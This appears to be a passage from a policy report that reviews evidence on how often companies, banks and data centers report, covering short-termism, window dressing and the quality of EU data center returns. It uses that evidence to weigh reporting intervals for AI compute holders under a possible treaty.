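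Before they switched, the volunteers' share prices had been slower to reflect profits than those of comparable companies, and afterwards they caught up. Companies that waited for the rule may have had less to gain, perhaps because their investors already learned enough from analysts or the business press. Butler and colleagues conclude that companies chose how often to report based on their investors' demand for accounts and the cheaper sources of information available. A company that had to report more often might also have cut back its voluntary announcements, as many British companies did with their sales and earnings figures after 2007.

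The volunteers' prices may have sped up for reasons other than more frequent reporting. They had been unusually slow, and unusual results often move back toward the average without any change in policy. Managers may also become more open in other ways when they choose to publish more reports.

Two studies used the same records, and one found that mandatory reports lowered the cost of equity while the other found no effect on how quickly share prices adjusted. Both findings can be true, because a few well-informed traders acting on private research can move a share price early. Publishing the figures would then help everyone else catch up with those traders without making the price adjust any faster.

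Another study of the period suggests that more frequent reporting had a benefit that Butler and colleagues' measures did not capture. Share prices reflected future profits better after compulsory increases in reporting between 1954 and 1972, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. UBC Sauder, the business school of researcher Jenna D'Adduzio, reports that returns on the switching companies' shares were 36 percent less predictive of long-term profits than those of companies already reporting quarterly, but only 7 percent less predictive after the switch. The effect was strongest at companies with seasonal sales or profits that changed a lot from year to year, where one annual figure is a poor guide to the next.

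A compute agreement would require holders to report, so the companies that the SEC forced to switch are the closer comparison. But a treaty body would probably have fewer other sources of information about a holder's chips than investors had about a listed company, so it might gain more from an additional report.

### Relying on other companies' news

When a company publishes nothing for a quarter, its investors look to other companies' results for information. Salman Arif noticed this as a trader at JP Morgan in the early 2000s, according to *Salman Arif*, a profile published by his business school, the Carlson School. Shares in foreign companies such as Britain's Vodafone moved sharply when an American company in the same industry, such as Verizon, announced its results.

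In *Does financial reporting frequency affect how earnings news travels around the world?*, an early version of the research, Arif and De George (2015) measured how shares in 31 countries moved over the three days around 2,731 quarterly announcements by leading American companies in the same industries between 2001 and 2012. For companies that reported half-yearly, they compared quarters in which the company would publish its own results with those in which it wouldn't.

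The published version of *The Dark Side of Low Financial Reporting Frequency* (Arif and De George, 2020) found that half-yearly reporters' shares were almost twice as sensitive to American companies' results in quarters without a report of their own. If Verizon's results moved such a share by 1 percent in a quarter when its company reported, they would move it by almost 2 percent in a quarter when it did not. An early version of the paper put the ratio at three, so its exact size is uncertain.

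The price movements reversed when the company published its own results, which suggests that investors had overreacted, and not just sensibly given industry news more weight when they had little else to go on. In the early version, someone who bought the shares that had fallen most on American news, and bet against those that had risen most, would have earned 0.84 percent over the three days around the companies' own next announcements. Most of that profit came from the shares that had fallen. There was no significant reversal after quarters in which the companies did report.

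If half-yearly reporters were riskier companies, that wouldn't explain why the same company reacted differently from one quarter to the next. Arif and De George also checked a group of EU companies that switched from half-yearly to quarterly reports around 2007. These companies became less sensitive to American news in the first and third quarters, when they had gained a report, and their sensitivity did not change in the second and fourth. This is better evidence about the effect of the reporting interval than a comparison between different companies, though the early version of the paper mentions it only in a footnote.

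Officials without a recent chip count might similarly read too much into a news story about one holder's purchases. This is an inference from how investors behave, and officials may be more cautious because they do not have to set a price every day.

### Keeping watch on managers

Shareholders and lenders also use reports to supervise managers. They can object to a wasteful takeover or a growing number of bad loans only if they learn about it in time.

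Downar, Ernstberger and Link (2018), in *The Monitoring Effect of More Frequent Disclosure*, studied how investors valued companies' cash during the period when EU law aligned reporting rules that had differed between and within countries. A euro in a company's bank account should be worth about a euro to its shareholders, unless they expect managers to waste some of it. Investors valued the cash of half-yearly reporters less than that of quarterly reporters, and the difference shrank when the half-yearly reporters began to report more often.

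The effect was stronger at companies with weak governance or poor-quality accounts, where supervision should help most. But the study measures what investors believed, not how much money managers wasted. The EU rule also required only a mostly descriptive statement, so either fairly limited reports were enough to reassure investors, or something else about these companies changed at the same time.

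In *Banks' Financial Reporting Frequency and Asset Quality*, Balakrishnan and Ertan (2018) studied banks from 2000 to 2014. They found that after a bank began quarterly reporting, its nonperforming loans, on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed, fell by about 11 percent relative to those of other banks. If 4 percent of a bank's loans had been nonperforming, the share would fall to about 3.6 percent.

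The improvement was greater in countries with weaker deposit insurance. Depositors who could lose their savings have more reason to read a bank's reports and move their money, so this fits the idea that outside pressure improved lending. Quarterly reporters also paid lower interest on deposits, and insurance against their default cost less, which suggests that the people lending to these banks saw them as safer. However, banks have some discretion over when to classify a loan as nonperforming, so part of the 11 percent could reflect changed classification instead of better lending.

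### Choosing the longer interval before bad news

The studies so far compare fixed intervals or one-off changes. The SEC's 2026 proposal would let a company choose its reporting interval again every year. Alquist and Lewis argue that this creates a separate problem, because managers would make the choice in the annual report, when they already know something about how the new year is going.

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 million a quarter, but by March its managers can see that it will earn only $4 million in the first quarter. The table shows what investors would learn, depending on the reporting interval the managers choose and on what happens next.

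| Second-quarter profit | If the company reports quarterly | If it reports half-yearly |
|---|---|---|
| $16 million (recovery) | $4 million in May, $16 million in August | $20 million in August |
| $4 million (no recovery) | $4 million in May, $4 million in August | $8 million in August |

If business recovers after a bad first quarter, the half-yearly total matches what investors expected, and they may never learn that the quarter was bad. If it doesn't recover, they learn three months later than they would have with quarterly reports. If the first quarter had been unexpectedly good, the managers could still have chosen half-yearly reports and announced the good news in a press release. So the longer interval lets them delay bad news without having to delay good news.

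The smallest companies would have the most time before choosing, because their annual reports are due only when the first quarter is almost over.

The evidence is indirect because no company has yet used the proposed option. Alquist and Lewis cite research showing that managers delay bad news more than good news. They also cite a study in which companies that stopped giving quarterly profit forecasts had performed worse beforehand than companies that continued. Because those forecasts are voluntary, unlike 10-Qs, the study only suggests which companies might want to report less often.

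Investors would also know that a company might choose half-yearly reports because its business is stable or because its managers are hiding something. If they couldn't tell which, they might pay less for shares in all companies that report half-yearly. That would be unfair to the stable companies, but it would also make the option less attractive to managers with bad news, because choosing it would look suspicious. There is another deterrent, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In a half-yearly system where companies may report quarterly, a company gets less attention from investors when many of its competitors report more often.

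These pressures may not be enough for a company in serious trouble, which has the most to gain from a delay. Alquist and Lewis propose requiring companies to keep their chosen interval for a minimum period. Managers who can predict the next quarter usually know much less about results more than a year away, so a commitment of several years would be harder to exploit. A company that voluntarily published quarterly figures would also have to continue for the whole period. Alquist and Lewis acknowledge that this would only discourage strategic switching and would not replace the information missing from the longer intervals.

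If a compute agreement let holders whose compute stock rarely changed report less often, the same reasoning would favor having the treaty body decide well in advance who qualified.

### What event reports can replace

Some of the missing information would still reach investors through Form 8-K. Alquist and Lewis cite a 2019 study by McMullin, Miller and Twedt, which examined the SEC's 2004 decision to require these reports for more kinds of events. Companies in the study went from reporting about 121,000 items a year to 224,000. Share prices then reflected new information sooner within each quarter, and they improved most in this respect at companies whose reporting had increased the most.

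The SEC shortened the filing deadline at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reporting more events and how much from reporting them faster. More importantly, these companies still filed quarterly reports, so the study shows that event reports are a useful addition to quarterly reports but does not test whether they could substitute for a missing one.

Event reports would be a poor replacement for quarterly reports when change is gradual. A company has to file an 8-K when it signs an important contract or replaces its chief executive, but if customers slowly buy less over five months, there may be no single event to report. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors that opposes the SEC's proposal, argues that event reports can't provide the overall picture that a quarterly report does.

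Companies could publish quarterly profit in a press release instead. The council replies that executives do not have to certify these releases and that, unlike a 10-Q, they need not include machine-readable data. It also points to the stricter legal liability for a 10-Q, but the financial statements in a 10-Q are exempt from Section 18, so that difference is smaller than it seems. In a 2026 CFA Institute survey that the council quotes, 69 percent of respondents said the extra information in a 10-Q had affected their view of a company, and 57 percent expected quarterly press releases to contain less if companies could report half-yearly. The 57 percent were only predicting, but what they expected fits what happened in Vienna once quarterly reports became voluntary.

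Companies can also make an event report easier to overlook. *Companies hide negative news by issuing unrelated press releases alongside SEC filings* (Roddel, 2023) describes a University of Notre Dame study of nearly 50,000 8-Ks filed between 2005 and 2018 on the same day as a press release. When the 8-K contained bad news, managers tended to issue a press release about something else.

A treaty body would probably read every notice it received, so distraction should matter less for compute. Silence would be harder to interpret, because a holder that sends no notice for four months may have moved no chips or may have moved some without reporting it. A full declaration has a due date, so the recipient knows when one is missing. An agreement that relied on event notices could reduce this problem by requiring holders to confirm every month that they had nothing to report, although a dishonest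 holder could still send a false confirmation.

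## Does frequent reporting change what companies do?

A manager who knows when outsiders will see a figure can change the business to improve that figure. Many supporters of half-yearly reporting argue that quarterly reports cause short-termism, such as putting off worthwhile spending. The evidence is mixed. American companies that had to report more often between 1950 and 1970 invested less afterwards, but studies of the UK and Singapore found no such effect. The evidence is clearer that some banks shrink their balance sheets for a few days around the reporting date.

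CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a survey of 401 senior financial executives, most of whom said they would delay or cancel a worthwhile project to avoid missing a quarterly profit target. More than three-quarters said they would give up some of the company's value to keep its profits smooth. Paul Polman, who ended full quarterly reports when he ran the consumer goods company Unilever, said his managers then stopped discussing whether to delay a brand launch by a month or two. But companies that report half-yearly also have profit targets, so these statements don't show how much a longer interval would help.

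### Why managers might do it even if nobody is fooled

Suppose a company's true profit is $10 million. Its managers can add $2 million to this year's reported profit by putting off repairs, which will then cost $3 million next year. Investors know that managers do this, so they subtract $2 million from whatever profit the company reports. If the managers did the repairs on time and reported $10 million, investors would conclude that the true figure was $8 million. So the managers put off the repairs and report $12 million. Investors correctly conclude that the true figure is $10 million, but the delay has wasted $1 million.

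*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) sets out this argument as a formal model. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, because managers and investors would both be better off if managers all stopped, but no manager gains by stopping alone. It also notes that the argument holds only if managers care about the share price in the near future and investors can't tell spending that will pay off later from spending that won't.

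Stein's argument doesn't depend on the reporting interval. *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) does consider the interval, comparing a company that reports at two dates with one that reports only at the second. In this invented example, the company can spend $10 million on a quick project, a slow project or neither. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the average cash each project brings in.

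| Project and business conditions | By the first date | By the second date | Over its whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project, good conditions | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Slow project, good conditions | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Quick project, bad conditions | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Slow project, bad conditions | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The slow project is always the better of the two, but both lose money in bad conditions. Managers have some private information about which conditions are likely. Investors can see that the company has spent $10 million, but not which project it chose or what the managers know. Some shareholders will sell at the first date and the rest at the second, and managers try to get them the highest average share price. The managers have no bonuses or careers to protect, so any short-termism in the model comes only from the share price.

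If investors knew everything the managers knew, the share price would already reflect the cash the slow project would bring in later, so managers would never choose the quick project, however many shareholders planned to sell early.

If the company reports only at the second date, managers still choose the slow project, because it has brought in more cash by then and there is no first-date figure for the quick project to improve.

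A report at the first date changes this. A slow project in good conditions has brought in only $3 million by then, less than a quick project in bad conditions. Investors can't see which project the company chose, so they take the low figure as a sign of bad conditions and the share price falls. If enough shareholders plan to sell at the first date, managers choose the quick project, even though it earns less over its life.

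The extra report can also discourage bad investments. When investors know little, a company with poor prospects can invest anyway and hope that they mistake it for a better one. Gigler and colleagues show that if shareholders are patient enough for managers to keep choosing the slow project, a second report discourages some of these investments and has no downside in the model. If shareholders are impatient, the company may make fewer bad investments but earn less on its good ones, and either effect could be larger. In some cases the extra report doesn't reduce bad investment at all.

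The model shows that frequent reporting can cause short-termism, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does. It also leaves out accounting estimates and assumes that investors learn as much from a combined figure for both periods as from two separate ones.

Laboratory experiments give some support to the concern that frequent reporting makes managers short-sighted. Gigler and colleagues cite one in which experienced financial managers became short-sighted when they faced both frequent reports and strong pressure from the share price. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a later experiment, found that frequent reporting modestly increased short-termism without the expected reduction in overinvestment. Letting managers announce non-binding investment plans did reduce overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. Participants weren't risking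 a real company's money, so the results are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how large the effect is.

### American companies invested less

Kraft and colleagues looked for the effect in the 1950s and 1960s records that Butler and colleagues had collected. They identified 545 cases in which a company increased its reporting frequency because of an SEC rule or pressure from the American Stock Exchange, which in 1962 began urging its companies to report quarterly. They paired each case with a company that already reported quarterly and was similar in size and industry, then compared investment for up to five years before and after the change.

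Relative to the comparison companies, annual capital spending fell by 1.9 percent of total assets. Growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, fell by 1.5 percent of total assets. The average company in the researchers' wider sample spent 8.6 percent of its assets on capital projects each year, so a fall of 1.9 points would be a cut of more than a fifth. The decline lasted at least five years.

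In the third to fifth years after the change, the companies' return on assets was 1.4 percentage points lower relative to the comparison companies, and their annual sales growth was 5.8 points lower. If they had invested less because closer scrutiny from outsiders stopped them from wasting money, they should have become more productive.

The pattern across industries also fits short-termism. Investment fell by about 3 percent of assets in industries where capital projects took longer to pay off, but did not fall significantly in the others. Companies did not cut back on inventories or other short-term assets.

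A less worrying possible explanation for some of the decline is that fast-growing companies were maturing. The companies that had to report more often were investing more than the comparison companies before the change and about the same amount afterwards, which fits that explanation. Kraft and colleagues tested it by matching companies on their earlier investment and growth prospects, and separately by adjusting for their age. The estimates barely changed, so maturing is unlikely to explain the whole decline, although the researchers could adjust only for what the old records contained.

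The results are less useful for choosing between three months and six, because the main estimate combines companies that moved to quarterly reports with some that went from annual to half-yearly reports in 1955. It therefore measures the effect of reporting more often in general.

The old records also contained too little about research spending to study it. Patents are a partial substitute. *Too Much Information?* (Brannon and Jennings, 2020), which argues for less frequent reporting, cites research by Renhui Fu and others on companies that had patents. An increase in reporting frequency left such a company with about two fewer patents, a loss worth $2.25 million. The article doesn't give the number of patents these companies usually had, so it's hard to judge how large that loss was.

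Other research on the same period is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors became more short-sighted. Fu and colleagues found that more frequent reporting lowered the return investors required, which should have encouraged investment. Kraft and colleagues respond that a lower required return may not raise investment if investors also misjudge projects that take a long time to pay off. But the study of how well share prices predicted profits found that investors paid more attention to long-term earnings after the change, according to the American Accounting Association. If investors were looking further ahead, managers had less reason to neglect the long term. Managers may have expected a reaction from investors that never came, or investment may have fallen for another reason.

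### A disputed result from the EU

Managers can also meet a profit target without canceling a large project, for example by cutting advertising or producing more than the company can sell. Researchers call changing the business itself to improve a figure "real activities manipulation."

Overproduction raises reported profit because companies spread factory costs over every unit they make and deduct each unit's share only when it sells. Suppose a factory costs $12 million a quarter to run, however many pumps it makes. If it makes 12,000 pumps and sells 10,000, each pump carries $1,000 of that cost, and the company deducts $10 million from the quarter's revenue. If it makes 15,000 and still sells 10,000, each pump carries $800, and the company deducts $8 million. Reported profit is $2 million higher, and 3,000 more unsold pumps sit in the warehouse.

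In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Ernstberger, Link and colleagues (2017) found more of this manipulation at companies that had to start publishing the EU's interim management statement than at comparison companies. The effect was stronger where investors put more pressure on the share price and where the statements contained less information, according to a summary by Ernstberger (2016). Company performance improved briefly and then declined, as one would expect if managers were raising current profits at the expense of future ones. An early draft, *The real business effects of quarterly reporting* (2011), also reported larger effects at companies with more short-term investors and less analyst coverage.

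Nallareddy and colleagues object that the study relied on one of the commercial databases that fill in missing quarters, and that its two groups of companies came from different countries, so national differences could have affected the result. They also find the estimates of manipulation suspiciously large. In one analysis, estimated manipulation was 1.567 times the companies' earnings. Researchers can't observe this manipulation directly, so they estimate each company's normal production and spending and treat any difference from the actual figures as manipulation. An unusual but honest business decision can therefore be counted as manipulation.

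When Nallareddy and colleagues repeated the analysis for the UK with reporting dates they collected by hand, they found no increase in manipulation. This is good evidence against an effect in the UK, but it doesn't rule one out elsewhere in the EU. The original result needs a similar check with better data before anyone relies on it.

### No fall in investment in the UK or Singapore

The UK researchers also looked for the fall in investment that Kraft and colleagues had found in the United States. They measured capital spending, fixed assets, research and development, and intangible assets such as patents. After the quarterly rule began, capital spending fell by about 1 percent of assets at companies that had to start reporting quarterly, but it also fell at companies that already did. The difference between the groups was not significant on any measure.

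There was still no effect among biotechnology and oil companies, whose projects take a long time to pay off, or among companies that published both sales and earnings each quarter. The second check is weak because very few of the companies that had to start reporting quarterly published both.

Investment also did not rise at the 45 companies that stopped quarterly reporting when the UK ended the rule. But that test covers only 2014 and 2015, and a company that felt free to plan further ahead might need more than a year to approve a new factory and start paying for it.

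Singapore provides a cleaner comparison because, from 2003, it required quarterly accounts only from companies with shares worth more than S$75 million. Companies just above and just below that line probably differ little except for the rule, so researchers can compare them to estimate its effect. Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus (2019) did this in *The effect of mandatory quarterly reporting on firm value* and found that compulsory quarterly reporting reduced the value of companies near the threshold by about 5 percent. They found no evidence that it led to short-sighted investment or made investors better informed.

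The cost of producing the reports could explain the whole loss. Five percent of S$75 million is S$3.75 million, which at a discount rate of 8 percent is the present value of paying S$300,000 a year forever. That is a plausible cost for the additional reports if Singapore's costs were close to the SEC's estimates. Alquist and Lewis therefore warn against counting the 5 percent as a cost of short-termism when the calculation already includes the saving on paperwork.

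Kajüter and colleagues also found signs that companies exempt from the rule benefited from the information in larger companies' quarterly reports. Quarterly reports from a small company near the threshold may add little to what investors already know from its larger competitors, but that wouldn't be true if the larger companies stopped reporting quarterly too.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What companies had to start publishing | Main result |
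|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues | Half-yearly or quarterly accounts in the US, 1950–1970 | Investment fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of assets |
| Ernstberger and colleagues | Descriptive quarterly statements in the EU | More manipulation of business activities |
| Nallareddy and colleagues | Descriptive quarterly statements in the UK | No measurable effect on investment |
| Kajüter and colleagues | Quarterly accounts from companies near the S$75 million threshold | Value fell by 5 percent, with no sign of short-sighted investment |

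Kraft and colleagues attribute the difference between the American and British results to what the reports contained. In the theory, managers avoid slow projects because a low profit figure would mislead investors, but most British quarterly statements had no profit figure. This is a good explanation for the UK, but not for Singapore, where companies had to publish full quarterly accounts.

Singapore's result may differ because it applies only to small companies. If few investors react to a small company's quarterly profit, its managers have less reason to raise that profit at the expense of later years. The researchers also measured different things. Ernstberger and colleagues could be right about manipulation even though the UK researchers found no change in investment, because a company could delay an advertising campaign by three weeks to meet a target without changing how much it invests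 over several years.

The American evidence is old, and the effect could be larger or smaller today. Kraft and colleagues think it might be larger because investors and managers have become more focused on short-term share prices. But managers now also face quarterly announcements, analysts' forecasts and their own profit guidance. When investors already expect all of these, an official report adds less pressure, and removing it may not relieve much.

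Alquist and Lewis make the second argument, much as Park did in 2020. They expect most companies that file half-yearly to keep announcing quarterly profits. The SEC's proposal would therefore reduce short-termism most at companies that stopped these announcements, but investors in those companies would also lose the most information.

Some large investors accept that trade-off. In *Corporate reporting frequency and long term value creation* (2025), Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, supports moving away from compulsory quarterly reports. It also wants better reports and changes in how companies and investors behave, so it doesn't expect a longer interval to solve the problem by itself.

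More frequent reporting probably reduced investment at some American companies before 1970, but there is no good evidence that moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports would raise it today. This concern also matters little for confidential compute declarations, because investors would never see the figures. A compute holder would have more reason to reduce its holdings temporarily around each reporting date, as some banks do with their balance sheets.

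### Banks that shrink at quarter-end

Regulators limit how much banks can borrow by using the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital (broadly, the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business) divided by its total assets. A bank with a higher ratio can absorb larger losses. If regulators measure the ratio only on the last day of the quarter, a bank can improve it by reducing its assets for that day.

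Suppose a bank has $40 billion of capital and normally holds $1,000 billion of assets, a capital-to-assets ratio of 4 percent. For two days it cuts its assets to $800 billion by lending less and repaying some of its debt. The table compares the ratio it would report under three rules for a 90-day quarter.

| Assets the rule uses | Bank shrinks only at quarter-end | Bank shrinks at every month-end |
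|---|---|---|
| Last day of the quarter | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Average of three month-ends | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Average of all 90 days | 4.0% | 4.1% |

With a monthly average, the bank has to shrink three times to get the full benefit, and shrinking for two days barely lowers a daily average.

Shortening the reporting interval is a weaker remedy. If the bank reported every three months instead of every six, it would have to shrink four times a year instead of twice, but the figure would look just as good on each reporting date.

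In daily market data, the practice appears as a sudden drop shortly before quarter-end that reverses a few days later. Much of it takes place in repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities such as bonds. Many repos last only a day, so a bank can stop and restart them quickly. The economist Benjamin Munyan estimated in 2015 that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at each quarter-end. American banks already had to calculate their leverage ratio from average assets, while many foreign banks had to meet theirs only at quarter-end. That difference suggests the quarter-end rule influenced the foreign banks' behavior, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

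Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, used a more aggressive method. It recorded some repos as permanent sales of securities, which removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of its second quarter that year. It bought the securities back soon afterwards.

Banks can improve another measure in this way. Each year the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international banking standards, scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure could do, and those with higher scores need more capital. The scores relied on year-end figures, so a bank could lower its score by shrinking in December. In March 2024 the committee proposed that banks report most of these figures as averages over the year.

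Averages cost more to produce because the bank needs reliable figures for many dates. But they let a regulator track a bank's position more often than the bank reports it. A quarterly report, for example, can contain an average of daily figures.

A compute declaration could do the same by giving the average and highest number of chips at each site since the last declaration, as well as the number on the reference date. A holder that shipped chips away for a week in June would then gain little, provided it kept honest daily records. Inspectors could check the count on the reference date by visiting the site, but they would need delivery records or continuous monitoring to check the average.

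## How often have governments asked AI compute holders to report?

American and EU officials have set or proposed reporting intervals of three months to a year for AI developers and data centers. The best evidence on data quality comes from the EU, where data center operators have to report energy use only once a year. Even so, many of the first reports were late, incomplete or implausible.

| Rule or draft | Main content | Interval | Status |
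|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Very large training runs and computing clusters, including planned ones | Three months | Still a proposal when the president revoked the order behind it |
| US export authorization for data centers abroad (2024) | Inventory of controlled chips received | Six months | Took effect in October 2024 |
| EU data center returns (2024) | Energy and water use, power capacity, server capacity | One year | In force |
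| US survey of cryptocurrency miners (2024) | Electricity use | One month | Abandoned after a lawsuit |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Summaries of risk assessments | Three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | In force since January 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (2025) | Register of AI chips | 90 days | Researchers' draft |

### Quarterly notices to the Commerce Department

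In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent model developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September (Federal Register, 2024).

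A company would have to report if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have to report acquiring or developing a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second. At NVIDIA's published speeds, such a cluster would need about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the calculations. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

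Notices would be due on the 15th of April, July, October and January, 15 days after each quarter ended. A large American company gets 40 days to file its 10-Q, but the notice would be much simpler, an email listing the relevant activities. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If the questions came immediately, the full answers might arrive 45 days after the quarter, about as late as a 10-Q, but the bureau could still hear about a new cluster within about two weeks of the quarter's end.

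The notices would mostly have covered changes in companies' holdings rather than totals. A company that had reported a cluster and then changed nothing would only have had to confirm that each quarter, and could have stopped after seven confirmations in a row. This would have helped officials tell "no change" from "no report". But the notices might not have kept a chip total up to date. The text of the rule covers acquiring and developing clusters but not selling them, although the accompanying explanation says companies would report any changes to earlier information.

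The bureau said it chose a quarterly schedule because the government needed timely information and fixed dates would help companies plan. It asked for comments on the interval and for alternatives. It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 83 hours a quarter, compared with the 135 hours of staff time that the SEC assumes for a 10-Q. Much of the 83 hours would probably go into questions about model safety and security, so we can infer little from the estimate about how long it would take to count chips.

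President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had adopted the rule. The proposal shows what officials considered practical, but it produced no quarterly reports that anyone could check for accuracy.

### Six-monthly inventories from data centers abroad

The same bureau had more success with a rule for foreign data centers. It approves trustworthy foreign buyers in advance through its Validated End User program, so exporters don't need a separate license for each shipment. The bureau opened the program to data centers on October 2, 2024, with additional requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

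One of these was a report every six months, in which approved data centers had to list their current inventory of items received under the program, when each arrived and who received it (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This was closer to a compute declaration than the quarterly notices were, because it included items the data center currently held. But it apparently left out chips bought in other ways, so even an accurate inventory could miss much of the site's computing power.

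Companies that re-exported chips to these data centers, sending them on from another country, also had to report every six months, giving the buyer's name and the quantity and value of the goods. Re-exporters using the general version of the program had to report only once a year. Officials could compare the two sets of reports to find deliveries that one side had missed or recorded wrongly, but they might not notice if a data center later moved a chip elsewhere and kept it on its list.

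The rules changed again in January 2025, when the bureau issued a wider rule on exports of AI chips shortly before Biden left office. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a government notice to exporters, explains that the rule created two new authorizations for data centers, Universal and National Validated End User. Companies had until mid-May to comply with most of the rule. Just before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. With three changes in under eight months, even carefully prepared inventories might have been hard to compare from one report to the next.

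### What the EU asks for once a year

The EU has collected data from far more sites. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must file a return every year. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this is enough power for about 500 H100s. Governments use the returns to plan for and reduce energy and water use, so operators don't have to report chip counts. But they must report several items that a compute declaration would need, including each site's owner, location, power capacity and server capacity. Sites that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt.

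The first returns covered 2023 and were due on September 15, 2024. Since then, returns have been due on May 15 for the previous calendar year, according to the guide *Energy Efficiency Directive* from EUDCA, the European data center industry's association. On the day before the May 2027 deadline, officials relying on the previous round would have figures for 2025, which ended 499 days earlier.

The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that EU data center capacity is expected to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 gigawatts in 2030, or about 18 percent a year. At that rate, true capacity would on average be about 16 percent higher than the latest annual figure, even if every operator reported accurately and on time. That gap may be acceptable for planning power grids, but it would be much wider for a compute holder that doubled its stock every year.

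### How many sites reported

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) examines the first round of reporting. The consulting firm EY and two research institutes prepared it. By June 20, 2025, they had data from 770 sites, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Sites in the data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
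| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |

Six countries supplied no usable data. One of them, Estonia, sent ranges instead of exact figures.

The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because the estimated total may include sites too small to have to report. That total comes largely from a directory to which data centers submit their own details. Some of the 770 were also below the EU's threshold, partly because German law requires reports from 300 kilowatts upward. The number of reporting sites above 500 kilowatts is uncertain too, since one of the study's tables gives 608 and the size categories in another add up to 597.

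No country could tell the researchers exactly how many data centers it had, so officials could not calculate how many returns were missing or contact every operator that had not filed one. A treaty body without an independent list of large chip holders would have the same problem, whatever reporting interval it chose.

Some returns for 2023 were also still arriving in June 2025, nine months after the deadline and a month after the next year's returns were due. If returns had been quarterly and just as late, three more would have come due before the first arrived.

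### Figures that could not both be right

Most operators who filed filled in the basic items. About 97 percent gave a usable figure for total energy use and 94 percent for installed IT power, compared with 73 percent for the average temperature of waste heat. Few errors showed up in simple comparisons either. For example, in 99 percent of returns, the reported energy use of the IT equipment was no higher than that of the whole site.

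More problems appeared when the researchers calculated ratios between the reported figures.

| Ratio | What it compares | Share judged reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Power density | Installed power and floor area | 88.4% |
| Full-load hours | Energy use and installed power | 68.7% |
| Power usage effectiveness | The whole site's energy use and the IT equipment's energy use | 86.1% |
| Water usage effectiveness | Water use and the IT equipment's energy use | 93.5% |

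Full-load hours are the number of hours a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Suppose a site reports that it has 1 megawatt of IT equipment and that the equipment used 20 million kilowatt-hours in a year. The equipment would have needed to run for 20,000 hours, but a year has only 8,760. At least one of the reported power and energy figures must be wrong, although each might look reasonable alone.

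The study rates 76.8 percent of the participating sites as reliable. This figure is rough because it counts 151 potentially unreliable sites in total but 183 for full-load hours alone, so the total can't include every site that failed a check. Some odd values may also be correct. A new data center might run its cooling for months before customers install many servers, which would make its energy use look extremely inefficient.

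A few bad entries can distort a total even if most returns are sensible. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power, but the median site reported only 1,287. Dividing average IT energy use by average installed power gives 905 full-load hours, or about 10 percent of the year. The same calculation with the medians gives about 48 percent. This may be because some operators entered watts instead of kilowatts, since the researchers list confusion over units among the likely causes of errors. Chip totals could be distorted similarly if some holders counted chips and others counted eight-chip servers.

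### Why annual returns were still unreliable

The long reporting interval did not prevent these errors, but the first round was an unusually hard test. The EU published the detailed rules on May 17, 2024, after the year they covered had ended. Operators had to reconstruct figures they might never have measured, although the rules let them omit many items in the first round if they explained why. About 85 percent of the operators who answered questions about the reporting website had also had technical problems with it, but that figure is based on only 12 people's answers.

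A more lasting problem was that many operators did not own the servers they had to report on. Over half of the reporting sites were colocation data centers, where customers rent space for their own servers. The operator may not know what those servers can do, and its contracts may prevent it from sharing what it does know. The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies and advises data centers, wrote that the duty to collect server and traffic data from tenants had "proved to be unworkable".

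Even willing tenants could get conflicting instructions. Operators were supposed to report how much work their servers could do, but the Uptime Institute found that Equinix, a large colocation company, had told tenants to report their servers' efficiency instead. Another operator was considering sending all its tenants a general letter asking for data, in the hope that nobody would reply. Operators also used different measures for ordinary servers and for the GPU servers common in AI. The capacity figures only had to cover equipment installed after June 6, 2024, according to EUDCA, so a correctly completed return could leave out most of a site's machines.

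Judging from the EU's experience, a compute agreement could avoid some of this by requiring chip owners to report their chips and building operators to report only power capacity and a list of tenants. This would also give inspectors two sources to compare.

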